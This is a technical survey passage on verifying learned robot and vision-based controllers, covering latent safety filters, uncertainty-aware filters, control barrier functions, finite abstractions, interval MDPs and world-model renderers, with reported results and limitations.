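Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the grid with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Their aim is to prevent failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. The method has four stages:

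1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions, including some failures.
2. Train a classifier on labeled images, so that its output ℓ(z) is negative for latent states that show a failure.
3. Train a value function V and a safety policy on rollouts in the world model.
4. While the robot works, predict the result of each action it is about to take. If V of the predicted state is above a threshold, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the safety policy's action.

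The third stage uses a modified recursion, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ·min{ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)]},

where E[V(z′)] is the average value of the next latent state z′. Discounting guarantees that the recursion has a unique solution, but it can give a doomed state a positive value. If the car is 9 metres from the wall at speed 5, it needs 10 metres to stop, so its true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value is about +0.86, because the large margin it has now outweighs the later crash. The effect disappears as γ approaches 1. The average can also hide danger, since a small chance of disaster may be outweighed by many good outcomes.

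In one simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. A Dreamer policy trained with a penalty for failures knocked one over in 36 per cent of 50 runs. With the filter, the failure rate fell to 20 per cent and the success rate rose from 64 to 80 per cent. At its strictest setting, a safety critic that estimates the risk of failure reduced failures to 22 per cent, but the robot left the task unfinished in 70 per cent of runs.

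The second test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Its world model represents each image as 256 patches of 384 numbers each. Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately weak policy to lift the bag by its closed end, and it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two of the M&M's bags, which were stiffer. The image encoder probably recognised them as bags, but the dynamics model had never learned how they move.

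### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A filter can only prevent accidents that its world model predicts. In an example from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that the training data never covered, but the world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. A value function trained on such rollouts rates the region as safe.

Their method, which *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* calls UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement u, after subtracting the randomness that each network itself predicts. The margin function becomes

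min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant, so the margin is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε. The rest of the method is the same, and the value function learns to avoid states from which the robot would be forced into unfamiliar situations.

In a simulated task of pulling the middle block out of a stack, the robot failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 runs with no filter, 30 per cent with the ordinary latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. UNISafe also filtered far more actions, 38 per cent compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary filter. A version of UNISafe that did not subtract the predicted randomness failed slightly less often, in 18 per cent of runs, but left the task unfinished in 28 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for UNISafe itself.

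Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, using held-out trajectories like those in the training data. This limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, which matters more for safety. Predictions for familiar transitions can also be wrong, and the networks may all make the same error.

### Smoother corrections

Both filters intervene only when the robot is about to become unsafe, and then they switch to the safety policy, which may abandon the task. A barrier function allows smaller corrections, because the filter can choose, from the actions that satisfy the step condition, the one closest to the robot's intended action. In principle, a safety value function can serve as this barrier, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that learned ones work badly.

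One reason is the failure classifier. Its output is almost constant on each side of the boundary and jumps in between, so the value function hardly distinguishes a cautious action from a risky one until it is too late. Nakamura and colleagues prove that if the margin function has a maximum slope of L, the slope of the discounted value function is at most

L × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γK)},

where K limits how much the dynamics can magnify a difference between two states, and γK must be below 1. A smooth margin therefore ensures a smooth value function. The bound does not prove the converse, that a steep margin must produce a steep value function, although their numerical example shows this happening. It also does not apply when the dynamics pull nearby states apart and γ is close to 1.

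LatentCBF adds a penalty on the classifier's slope between safe and failed examples. It trains the value function on actions from both the task policy and the safety policy, since the filter must evaluate both. At each step, the filter samples up to 7,600 actions, keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition according to the learned value function, and picks the one that best matches the task. This takes about 10 milliseconds because the filter does not run the world model for each action.

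On the real robot with the Skittles bag, the unfiltered policy spilled sweets in 62 per cent of 60 trials. Neither a switching filter nor LatentCBF allowed any spills, but the robot completed the task in 38 per cent of trials with the switching filter and 80 per cent with LatentCBF. Zero spills in 60 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent, and the trials used only three starting arrangements.

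### Which of these are proofs

| Method | State variables | Basis of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic barrier (Mazouz and colleagues) | 2 to 6 | proof of a minimum probability of safety in the model |
| Monotone barrier (Alavi and colleagues) | up to 13,659 | proof, for monotone systems only |
| HJ values on a grid (Gupta and Hwang) | 2 or 3 | numerical solution with estimated error limits |
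| Latent safety filter (Nakamura and colleagues) | 544 to 98,304 | learned approximation, no proof |
| UNISafe (Seo and colleagues) | latent state plus one uncertainty value | learned approximation, with a statistical limit on false alarms |
| LatentCBF (Nakamura and colleagues) | latent state | learned approximation, no proof |

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that their latent filters have no formal guarantee. Errors can enter through the world model, the failure classifier and the value function, and they leave open how these errors combine. They accept this because the alternatives require a formula for the failure and either equations of motion or an accurate simulator, and these are not available for loose sweets in a soft bag. An exact solution in the latent space would also be intractable. They note that even a perfectly optimised value function would give an assurance only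 relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

A learned value function can be checked after training if the true system is simple enough. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy did this for a simulated car with three state variables, using a filter that received only images and the car's heading. They computed the exact safety values on a grid and compared their signs with those of the learned values. The learned function wrongly classified about 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. They also started the car from 250 states in which the exact controller could guarantee safety, and the learned safety policy avoided a crash from 240 of them. The filter was less reliable at avoiding crashes than its accuracy as a monitor would suggest.

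Seo and colleagues made a similar comparison for a car whose training data contained no failures. UNISafe's value function correctly classified 95 per cent of the unsafe states as unsafe. When they raised the uncertainty threshold by 0.3, this fell to 43 per cent, so the result depended heavily on the threshold's calibration.

These comparisons measure average accuracy on a toy problem and cannot rule out errors between the grid points. A proof would have to show that, wherever V is above the filter's threshold, the state is safe and the safety policy's next action keeps V above the threshold. This is again the barrier condition, which involves only one step of the dynamics, but for the car's world model the verifier would have to check it throughout a 544-dimensional region.

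## Reducing the latent space to a finite model

The search for a barrier function can fail. Finite abstraction avoids that search by dividing the state space into cells and treating each cell as a node in a graph. Because the graph is finite, a computer can check every path through it, including infinite paths, so the proof needs no fixed horizon. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the graph is easier to build in a low-dimensional latent space.

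### Building and checking the graph

1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. Propagate each cell through the dynamics for one step, and draw an arrow to every cell that the result touches.
3. Label the cells that contain unsafe states or lie inside the goal.
4. Run a model checker, a program that determines which cells satisfy a specification on every path that starts there.
5. Split the cells that remain undecided, and repeat from step 2.

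An unnecessary arrow can only make the proof harder, but a missing arrow makes it unsound. Suppose a state x between 0 and 4 moves to 0.6x at each step. States from 3 upwards are unsafe, and the goal is to get below 1. Cells of width 1 give this graph:

| Cell | States after one step | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (goal) | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0 to 1, 1 to 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1 to 2 |
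| 3 to 4 (unsafe) | 1.8 to 2.4 | 1 to 2, 2 to 3 |

No arrow leads into the unsafe cell, so a system that starts below 3 stays safe forever. The graph does not prove that the system reaches the goal, because the cell from 1 to 2 has an arrow to itself. A path in the graph could stay there forever, although no real trajectory does. Splitting that cell at 1.5 removes the loop. The lower half leads only to the goal, and the upper half leads to the goal or the lower half, so every path reaches the goal.

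A model checker labels a cell "yes" if every path from it satisfies the specification, "no" if none does, and undecided otherwise. It can also handle more complex tasks, such as visiting two places in any order while avoiding a third.

### Why compression blurs the next state

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, build such a graph for a system whose equations are unknown. They train an encoder on sampled states and transitions, then divide the latent space into cells. The difficulty is that a compressed state may not determine its own successor. In their example, a system has two variables:

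- next x = x + y
- next y = 0.1x − y

The encoder keeps only the sum, z = x + y. The next value of z is (x + y) + (0.1x − y) = 1.1x, which depends on x alone, and z does not reveal x. Three states with z = 2 have quite different successors:

| x | y | z | Next z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |

The latent dynamics are therefore set-valued. If x and y both lie between 0 and 2, z = 2 can lead to anything from 0 to 2.2. A predictor that minimises squared error, like LeWorldModel's, would return a single value near the average, and a proof about that value would not cover the others.

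Reed and colleagues learn the whole set by adding a coordinate c for the information that the encoder drops, so that the next latent state is g(z, c). In the example, c could be x, and g would be 1.1c. The data contain no values of c, so a network infers them from the original states. Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, then fits g to the samples. It gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every z and c. In a slightly loosened form, the error bound for each latent coordinate is

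|g(z, c) − μ(z, c)| ≤ B·σ(z, c).

The verifier finds the range of μ over a cell and all values of c, widens it by the largest error, and draws an arrow from that cell to every cell the widened range touches.

The constant B limits the norm of g, which measures how complicated g is relative to the kernel. The kernel is the function the regression uses to compare data points. The user can calculate B from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much one step can magnify a small difference between states. For an unknown system, the user must assume this constant or estimate it from samples, and an estimate may be too low.

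The bound also assumes that g belongs to the kernel's family of functions. For the kernel in these experiments, that family contains only very smooth functions. Reed and colleagues reply that the assumption is standard and that functions in this family can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But the norm of the approximating function, and therefore B, can grow without limit as the approximation improves, so a close approximation does not guarantee a useful bound.

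### Carrying regions into the latent space and back

An ordinary encoder can fold the state space, mapping unrelated states to the same latent cell. Reed and colleagues give the example of a small ReLU network that has separate peaks at (−2, −2) and (2, 2) and maps both to the same value. They therefore use an input-convex network, in which every output is a convex function of the input. Because convexity alone does not prevent folding (|x| is convex but maps −1 and 1 to the same value), they also require strictly increasing activation functions and full-rank weight matrices. With these restrictions, the states that share a latent value form one connected region, and the boundary of an encoded convex region comes from the boundary of the original region.

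The verifier can therefore translate an unsafe region into the latent space by sampling. It draws points from the region (500,000 in the experiments), encodes them, finds the smallest convex set that contains the encoded points, and expands that set by a margin ε. The margin depends on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the number of samples and the chosen confidence. In a two-dimensional latent space, halving ε takes about four times as many samples.

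The goal needs the opposite treatment, because a latent goal cell must not contain the encoding of any state outside the goal. The verifier encodes samples from the goal, then removes any overlap with the enlarged encodings of states outside it. It trims the latent domain in the same way and treats everything outside the trimmed domain as unsafe.

The final guarantee combines steps of different strength:

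| Step | Strength |
|---|---|
| The latent regions represent the original ones correctly | confidence of at least 99.99 per cent |
| The graph includes every latent transition | certain, if B and the assumption about the kernel are correct |
| The model checker's result holds for the graph | certain |

The 99.99 per cent is the confidence that the samples captured the shape of the regions, not the chance of a safe run. Every trajectory from a "yes" cell satisfies the specification if the samples did capture that shape; otherwise, the same trajectory could fail every time. Bounding the encoder with CROWN-style methods would remove this uncertainty but require much more computation.

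To apply the result, a user encodes the system's starting state and looks up its cell. Describing the whole safe region in the original coordinates requires decoding, which Reed and colleagues do by searching for the state x whose encoding is closest to a given latent point. They describe this as a convex problem, but the distance from the encoding to the latent point need not be convex even when the encoder is. For example, eˣ is convex, but |eˣ − 1| is concave for negative x. A failed search therefore does not prove that a cell is empty. The safety result is not weakened, because a user can check any state the search finds by encoding it.

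### What the autoencoder method has verified

Reed and colleagues compressed every system to two latent dimensions. The table gives averages over five trials.

| System | Original dimensions | Time to build the graph (minutes) | Share of latent space verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying rotation | 3 | 8 | 99.999% |
| The same, with redundant variables | 6 | 30 | 100% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 6 | 70 | 47% |
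| Robot with range sensor | 26 | 104 | 48% |

For the first system, compression saved time and also removed an obstacle to the proof. A graph built from data in the original three dimensions could not prove that the system reaches the goal, because slow-moving variables produced arrows from cells to themselves, like the loop in the earlier example. The latent variables mixed slow and fast motion, which removed the loops. When the equations were known, a graph in the original space also verified every state, so the difficulty came from uncertainty about the dynamics as well as from the number of dimensions.

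The latent regions can be conservative. About 40 per cent of sampled trajectories from "no" cells hit the obstacle, but the rest reached the goal safely, so a "no" in the latent space does not mean the original system will fail.

The 26-dimensional system is a robot that moves on a flat floor with fixed obstacles. A neural network steers it using 24 distance readings and the direction to the goal. In one run, building the first graph took 11 minutes and ten rounds of refinement took two more hours. Each model check took less than a second. The learned latent space looked like a flipped and rescaled floor plan, which is unsurprising because the robot's two position coordinates determine all 26 numbers. The experiment shows that the method can find a simple structure behind many measurements, but not that it can handle 26 independent variables.

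The distance readings jump when an obstacle's edge comes into view, which violates the smoothness assumption. Reed and colleagues handle this by learning a connected set that covers the outcomes on both sides of a jump. The extra width of this set left some areas unverified.

Training the encoder can also fail. When Reed and colleagues removed terms from the loss function, the latent domain often collapsed to a line or a point, which made abstraction impossible. Some of the collapsed encoders had the smallest losses, so training loss alone is a poor guide to whether a latent space is suitable for verification.

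A finite abstraction of a latent space needs transitions between regions as well as the labelled regions themselves. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) group the latent states of driving images by their associated control action and enclose each group in a polytope. They then use alpha-beta-CROWN to check the controller's output over each polytope. They define no transitions between the polytopes, so the result covers one decision and not where the car goes next.

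### Transitions with probabilities

If the dynamics are noisy, an arrow needs a probability. A Markov decision process (MDP) gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. A cell contains many states with different probabilities, so the verifier uses an interval MDP, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each arrow:

- lower limit: at most the smallest probability of moving to q′ from any state in q
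- upper limit: at least the largest such probability

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) builds these intervals for a neural network with added Gaussian noise, the type of system Mazouz and colleagues studied, but with a separate network f for each action. Linear relaxation gives a box that contains f(x) for every x in the cell. The noise is most likely to carry the system into q′ when f(x) is closest to the centre of q′, and least likely when it is farthest away. For example, if q′ runs from 1 to 2, f(x) lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of reaching q′ is between 0.34 and 0.60.

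The model checker assumes that an adversary chooses the actual probabilities within the intervals. Suppose one action has these limits:

| Outcome | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Stay in the cell and try again | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The probabilities must sum to 1. In the worst case they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In the best case they are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, which gives 0.94. The true probability lies between these two values.

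The same calculation can choose the agent's actions by picking the strategy with the best worst case. The resulting lookup table comes with a guarantee and could replace a planner when there are only a few possible actions. Adams and colleagues refine the cells that contribute most to the gap between the two probabilities, splitting each one along the direction the network stretches most.

| State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Actions | Cells | Time |
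|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 20 | 4 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 (a car) | 4 × 50 | 7 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 × 100 | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

For the car, a uniform grid as fine as the smallest cells would have needed about five times as many cells. Later papers, including *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) and *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), also develop abstractions of noisy systems.

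### Dynamics models that express doubt

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Like the disagreement between UNISafe's networks, the spread of its predictions shows how uncertain the model is. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate a lower bound on the probability that an agent reaches a goal within N steps without entering an unsafe state. They work backwards:

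1. At step N, give goal cells a bound of 1 and all other cells 0.
2. For each safe cell, sample weights from the distribution and widen each sample into a small box of weights.
3. Propagate the cell, the action, the box of weights and a limited range of noise through the network with interval arithmetic.
4. Accept the box of weights if every next state has a bound of at least v, a threshold taken from neighbouring cells.
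5. Set the cell's new bound to v × (total probability of the accepted weights) × ηⁿ, then move back one step.

In the last factor, n is the number of state variables and η is 0.99 in the experiments. The factor accounts for the noise that step 3 leaves out, but it also limits how high a bound the method can prove. The main test problem has four state variables, so each step multiplies the bound by at most 0.96, and a state ten steps from the goal cannot receive a bound above 67 per cent, however safe it is.

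That problem is a point mass steering around obstacles, with a dynamics network of 50 hidden neurons. Wicker and colleagues also choose actions to maximise the bound. On their hardest benchmark, this more than quadrupled the number of certified states and more than tripled the average guaranteed probability, compared with an ordinary learned policy. Both figures are based on proved bounds, so part of the gain may come from choosing actions that are easier to verify. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning environments.

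The guarantee holds for one particular distribution over weights, which the training algorithm only approximates. It also assumes that the system draws new weights at every step. If the real system corresponds to a single unknown set of weights, its errors persist from step to step. A small bias repeated over ten steps adds up to ten times its size, while ten independent errors of that size typically add up to only about three times. The model may therefore understate how far the system can drift.

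### Learning a latent space that is already finite

Another option is to train the encoder to output one of finitely many latent states, which removes the need to divide the latent space into cells. Dreamer's codes are also discrete, but its memory vector is continuous, so Dreamer is not a finite model. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) introduced discrete latent models that a model checker can analyse exactly, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites this line of work. The early versions trained a policy and then compressed it. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy and the latent model together.

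The quality of the model depends on its transition loss L. For each state and action, there are two distributions over the next latent state. One comes from taking a real step and encoding the result, and the other comes from the latent model. L is the average total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If V is the true value of a state and V̄ the value that the latent model predicts, then

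average of |V − V̄| ≤ γL/(1 − γ).

Here the value is the probability of reaching the target safely, discounted by a factor γ at each step, so success after 100 steps counts as 0.37 if γ is 0.99. The average is over the states that the policy visits in the long run, so the error at an individual state may be much larger. A second bound covers the distribution of initial states, but it replaces the factor γ with the average length of an episode.

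Estimating L requires only sampled transitions. The estimate is 1 minus the average probability that the latent model assigned to the latent state that came next. With about 15,000 transitions, we can be 95 per cent confident that L is at most 0.01 above the estimate.

In the experiments, these limits ranged from 0.32 to 0.78, which was too high to guarantee anything. With γ = 0.99, even a loss of 0.32 gives a maximum error of about 32, for a value that always lies between 0 and 1. Limiting the average error to 0.1 would require a loss of about 0.001. Part of the problem is that the estimated loss increases with randomness as well as error. If the next latent state depends on a fair coin toss, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of one half, so its estimated loss is 0.5 although its true loss is 0.

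Delgrange and colleagues use these models to build a larger agent. The user supplies a map of connected rooms, and the agent learns one policy for each direction in which it can leave a room. A planner then chooses which exit to take. It needs only one state per doorway and direction, because the latent models supply the discounted probability of crossing each room safely. The planner must also track how the agent entered a room, since the best exit may depend on the entrance.

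Another theorem extends the error bound to the whole building if training covered the states the agent will meet there. The extended bound adds a term for errors in predicting how the agent enters each room and includes an unspecified constant.

The table shows some results for a grid world and the video game Doom. Delgrange and colleagues reused the same four policies in each environment when they added rooms or opponents.

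| Environment | Opponents | Reached the goal | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 3% | 0.0042 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions for Doom were close, although the agent saw camera images and the formal bound gave no guarantee. In the grid world they were too optimistic, by a factor of more than 40 in the second row. Predictions that are too optimistic are more dangerous than ones that are too pessimistic, because the planner uses these values to choose a route.

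### What each method takes as given

| Method | Data or access | Assumed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | sampled transitions without noise | Lipschitz constant, kernel norm, and every state that one step from the domain can reach | all starting states in "yes" cells, with high confidence |
| Adams and colleagues | a trained network for each action | the networks are correct, and the noise is Gaussian with known covariance | limits on the probability of success from every cell |
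| Wicker and colleagues | a trained Bayesian network | the weight distribution is correct, with new weights at each step | minimum probability of success within N steps |
| Delgrange and colleagues | a simulator that resets after each episode | a map of the rooms, and an encoder that never confuses safe, unsafe and target states | average error of the predicted value, with high confidence |

Adams, Wicker and their colleagues prove properties of a learned model, so their results need a separate bound on prediction error, such as one from conformal prediction. The other two methods compare the finite model with samples from the system itself.

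Reed and colleagues' method could also work for agents that use an MPC planner. It needs only samples of how the complete system moves from one state to the next, so the verifier would not have to analyse the planner's search. The planner would have to be deterministic and keep no memory between steps, which rules out the usual sampling planners unless they fix their random draws and start each search from scratch. Its sudden changes of action would also cause the same loss of precision as the jumps in the robot's distance readings.

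## World models that stand in for the camera

In the systems described so far, a learned network predicts what an action will do. For a car or a taxiing aircraft, engineers can often calculate the next position and speed with a few lines of physics, but they have no such equations for the image the camera will record there. If the controller steers from images, a verifier needs some model of the camera to follow a set of states through it. Researchers therefore train a renderer, a network that generates the matching image from a physical state. They call it a perception surrogate or, more recently, a world model.

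A renderer maps states to images, the reverse of a latent planner's encoder. The state consists of distances, angles and speeds, so "unsafe" is a simple inequality that needs no translation into a latent space, but the images become the difficult part.

### Once round the loop

With s for the state, g for the renderer, C for the controller and f for the known dynamics, one step of the system is

s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(g(s(t), z))),

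where z stands for anything else that changes the image, such as the light.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) includes a benchmark in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance to the vehicle and the car's speed. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another uses that estimate and the true speed to set the brake command u, between 0 and 1. The car then decelerates at 2.53 + 5.40u metres per second squared.

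1. State set: the distance lies between 30.0 and 30.6 metres and the speed between 12.0 and 12.3 metres per second.
2. Image set: the verifier bounds the renderer over those distances and every permitted z. In the simplest case, this gives a range of brightness for each pixel.
3. Action set: the verifier propagates the image set through the controller. Suppose u comes out between 0.4 and 0.6.
4. Next state set: the physics puts the distance between 29.39 and 30.0 metres and the speed between 11.71 and 12.07 metres per second.

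The next step starts from the new box, which is slightly larger than the old one. The renderer and controller together form a single network with only a few inputs, and the 1,024 pixels are an inner layer. A verifier can therefore tighten its bounds by splitting the state box, whereas splitting a box of 1,024 pixel values would be infeasible.

### GAN renderers and their noise inputs

The first renderers for this purpose were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to draw images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator receives the state and a few random numbers, which determine which of the possible images for that state it draws. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used a GAN for an aircraft that taxis down a runway using a camera on its wing. (Sydney Katz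 led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) The state is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The training images come from a flight simulator and are shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees ends up near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not rule out that the aircraft would leave the runway from some states near the edge where it points outwards.

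The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To measure what the proof might miss, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. One generator failed this test badly because it produced only views of the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would have left out every view with a clear dash, and the verifier's output would not have revealed the omission.

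Random inputs also make verification harder. The verifier must allow every combination of values, and a new one at every step, including combinations that produce smudged images unlike anything the camera records. Those images widen the range of actions, which enlarges the next state set. The inputs have no physical meaning, so there is no principled way to limit them. Katz and colleagues trained with two inputs between −1 and 1 but verified only the range from −0.8 to 0.8, because the edges produced flawed images. This excludes 36 per cent of the input range, although by their measure the generator still covered the training images about as well.

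Cai and colleagues went much further. Their braking generator takes four inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and they verified it with each input within 0.01 of zero. In a random draw, all four would fall in that range about four times in a billion. The results below for their generator therefore cover practically only one image per distance.

### How rounding to a grid can hide a safe system

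Cai and colleagues attributed the looseness of the earlier method to two causes. It bounded the action separately from the state, which discards the link between them, and it rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after each step. They instead bounded the renderer, controller and physics as one function and unrolled several steps before rounding. On the taxiing problem, joint analysis shrank the region in which the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 383. Also unrolling two steps shrank it to 240, but raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955. A first attempt with alpha-beta-CROWN had failed because its initial bounds on the steering angle reached 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations of motion is infinite.

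In the braking problem, rounding can make a safe state look unsafe. A car 60 metres from the obstacle, moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second, stops within three steps even without braking, after travelling less than 3 centimetres. But each cell covers 60 centimetres of distance and a speed range of 0.3 metres per second. After one step the reachable set slightly overlaps the next cell, and rounding restores the full range of speeds. The graph therefore allows the car to move forward one cell at a time until it hits the obstacle.

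Cai and colleagues proved none of the 10,000 cells safe with one-step analysis. They proved 384 safe by unrolling two steps and 2,669 by unrolling three. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When they slowed the controller from 20 decisions a second to 10, the undecided share fell from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, although the car drove slightly worse. At 5 decisions a second, the share fell to 3.5 per cent. Much of the undecided region was evidently due to the verification method rather than the car's behaviour.

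### A renderer without noise

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove z altogether. Their renderer draws exactly one image for each state. Training minimises

weighted pixel error + λ × (C(drawn image) − C(real image))².

The weights emphasise the parts of the image that matter for control. In the first version of the method these were the dark pixels, since the moving objects in the benchmarks are darker than the background. The second term penalises a rendered image if the controller acts differently on it than on the real image, even when the two look alike. Because this term depends on the controller, a new controller would need a new renderer.

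The tests cover 20 steps of four simulated tasks with images of 96 by 96 grey pixels: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging a pendulum, and emergency braking. For each box of starting states, the verifier computes an interval for the robustness, the margin by which the system meets its specification. A wholly positive interval proves success, a wholly negative one proves failure, and one that contains zero leaves the box undecided. With the same boxes and verifier, the intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the renderer than with a GAN. The renderer's trajectories also stayed 1.2 to 50 times closer than the GAN's to those of the loop with real images.

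On CartPole, the four verifiers that Geng and colleagues compared took about 0.07, 0.8, 53 and 894 seconds per box. Interval arithmetic was the fastest, but it settled none of the CartPole region even after 130,000 boxes. Linear relaxation, the next fastest, was the practical choice. Its best run used nearly 12,000 boxes, which would take four months with the slowest verifier.

The camera accounts for most of the remaining looseness. Geng and colleagues replaced the bounds on the renderer and controller with a densely sampled range of actions and measured how much the tube shrank. On average, the vision part caused 67 to 78 per cent of the excess width, depending on the task. Its share was 36 to 62 per cent for boxes one-hundredth as wide as the starting region and 83 to 96 per cent for boxes one-tenth as wide.

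This suggests splitting boxes along whichever direction most affects later camera images. On CartPole, a rule based only on the safety margin rarely splits the cart's speed, because the margin barely depends on it. A single image doesn't show the speed either, but the speed determines where the cart appears in later images. Geng and colleagues therefore split the coordinate that most affects the controller's actions over the following steps. Within 800 seconds, this left 8.18 per cent of a four-dimensional CartPole region undecided, compared with 21.88 per cent when the verifier halved every coordinate at once and 17.94 per cent when it halved only the widest. The second comparison is the fairest, and it shows an improvement by a factor of about two. On a four-dimensional version of the braking task, the new rule left 56 per cent undecided, and on the two-dimensional tasks it was no better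 than the best existing rule.

### An attempted transfer to the real camera

The first version of the work also gave a guarantee for the loop with the real camera, which in these tasks is the simulator's renderer. Geng and colleagues ran the system from random starting states, once with the simulator's images and once with images from the world model, and recorded the largest distance between the two trajectories. They used conformal prediction to calculate a margin that this distance should stay within on a new run with 95 per cent probability. They then widened the verified set by this margin and checked it against the goal again.

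| Task | Margin | Successful cells proved, without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| CartPole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

CartPole is affected most because a small error in the pole's angle grows quickly. With the GAN, CartPole's margin would have been 1.472, about 16 times as large.

Two details narrow the guarantee. The theorem covers every step, but the implementation widened only the last set, which is enough to show that the system is at its goal at step 20 but not that it avoided an obstacle on the way. The 95 per cent also applies to a start drawn at random from the whole region. If the draw is uniform, all the exceptions on CartPole could lie in 180 of its 3,600 cells, and a system that starts there would have no protection.

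In the University of Florida announcement *New preprint*, the group called it surprising that removing randomness had also made the model's behaviour more relevant to the real world. The proofs in the November 2026 version no longer extend beyond the loop with the renderer. Geng and colleagues list a statistical bound on the difference between that loop and the real system as future work.

### Latents with a physical meaning

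Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep z but make it something a person could measure. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, z is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the shapes in the image, and z then adjusts each channel of the renderer's last feature map, and of the image itself, by

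(1 + γ(z)) × channel + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z. A McCormick envelope, the same tool that OvertPoly applies to equations of motion, bounds the product. The design also avoids layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input and gives loose bounds. Batch normalisation does a similar job in training but becomes a fixed linear map afterwards.

The colour renderer has 28,591 parameters and takes half a minute to train on 150 simulated drives. Unlike Geng and colleagues, the team fits it to the images alone, without using the controller's output. Its structural similarity score on unseen frames was 0.82, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for a GAN with 3.86 million parameters. The comparison favours the new renderer, because the test frames came from the same set of simulated drives as its training data and it received the true altitude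 of the sun. The GAN's training data are unpublished, and its noise inputs stayed at zero.

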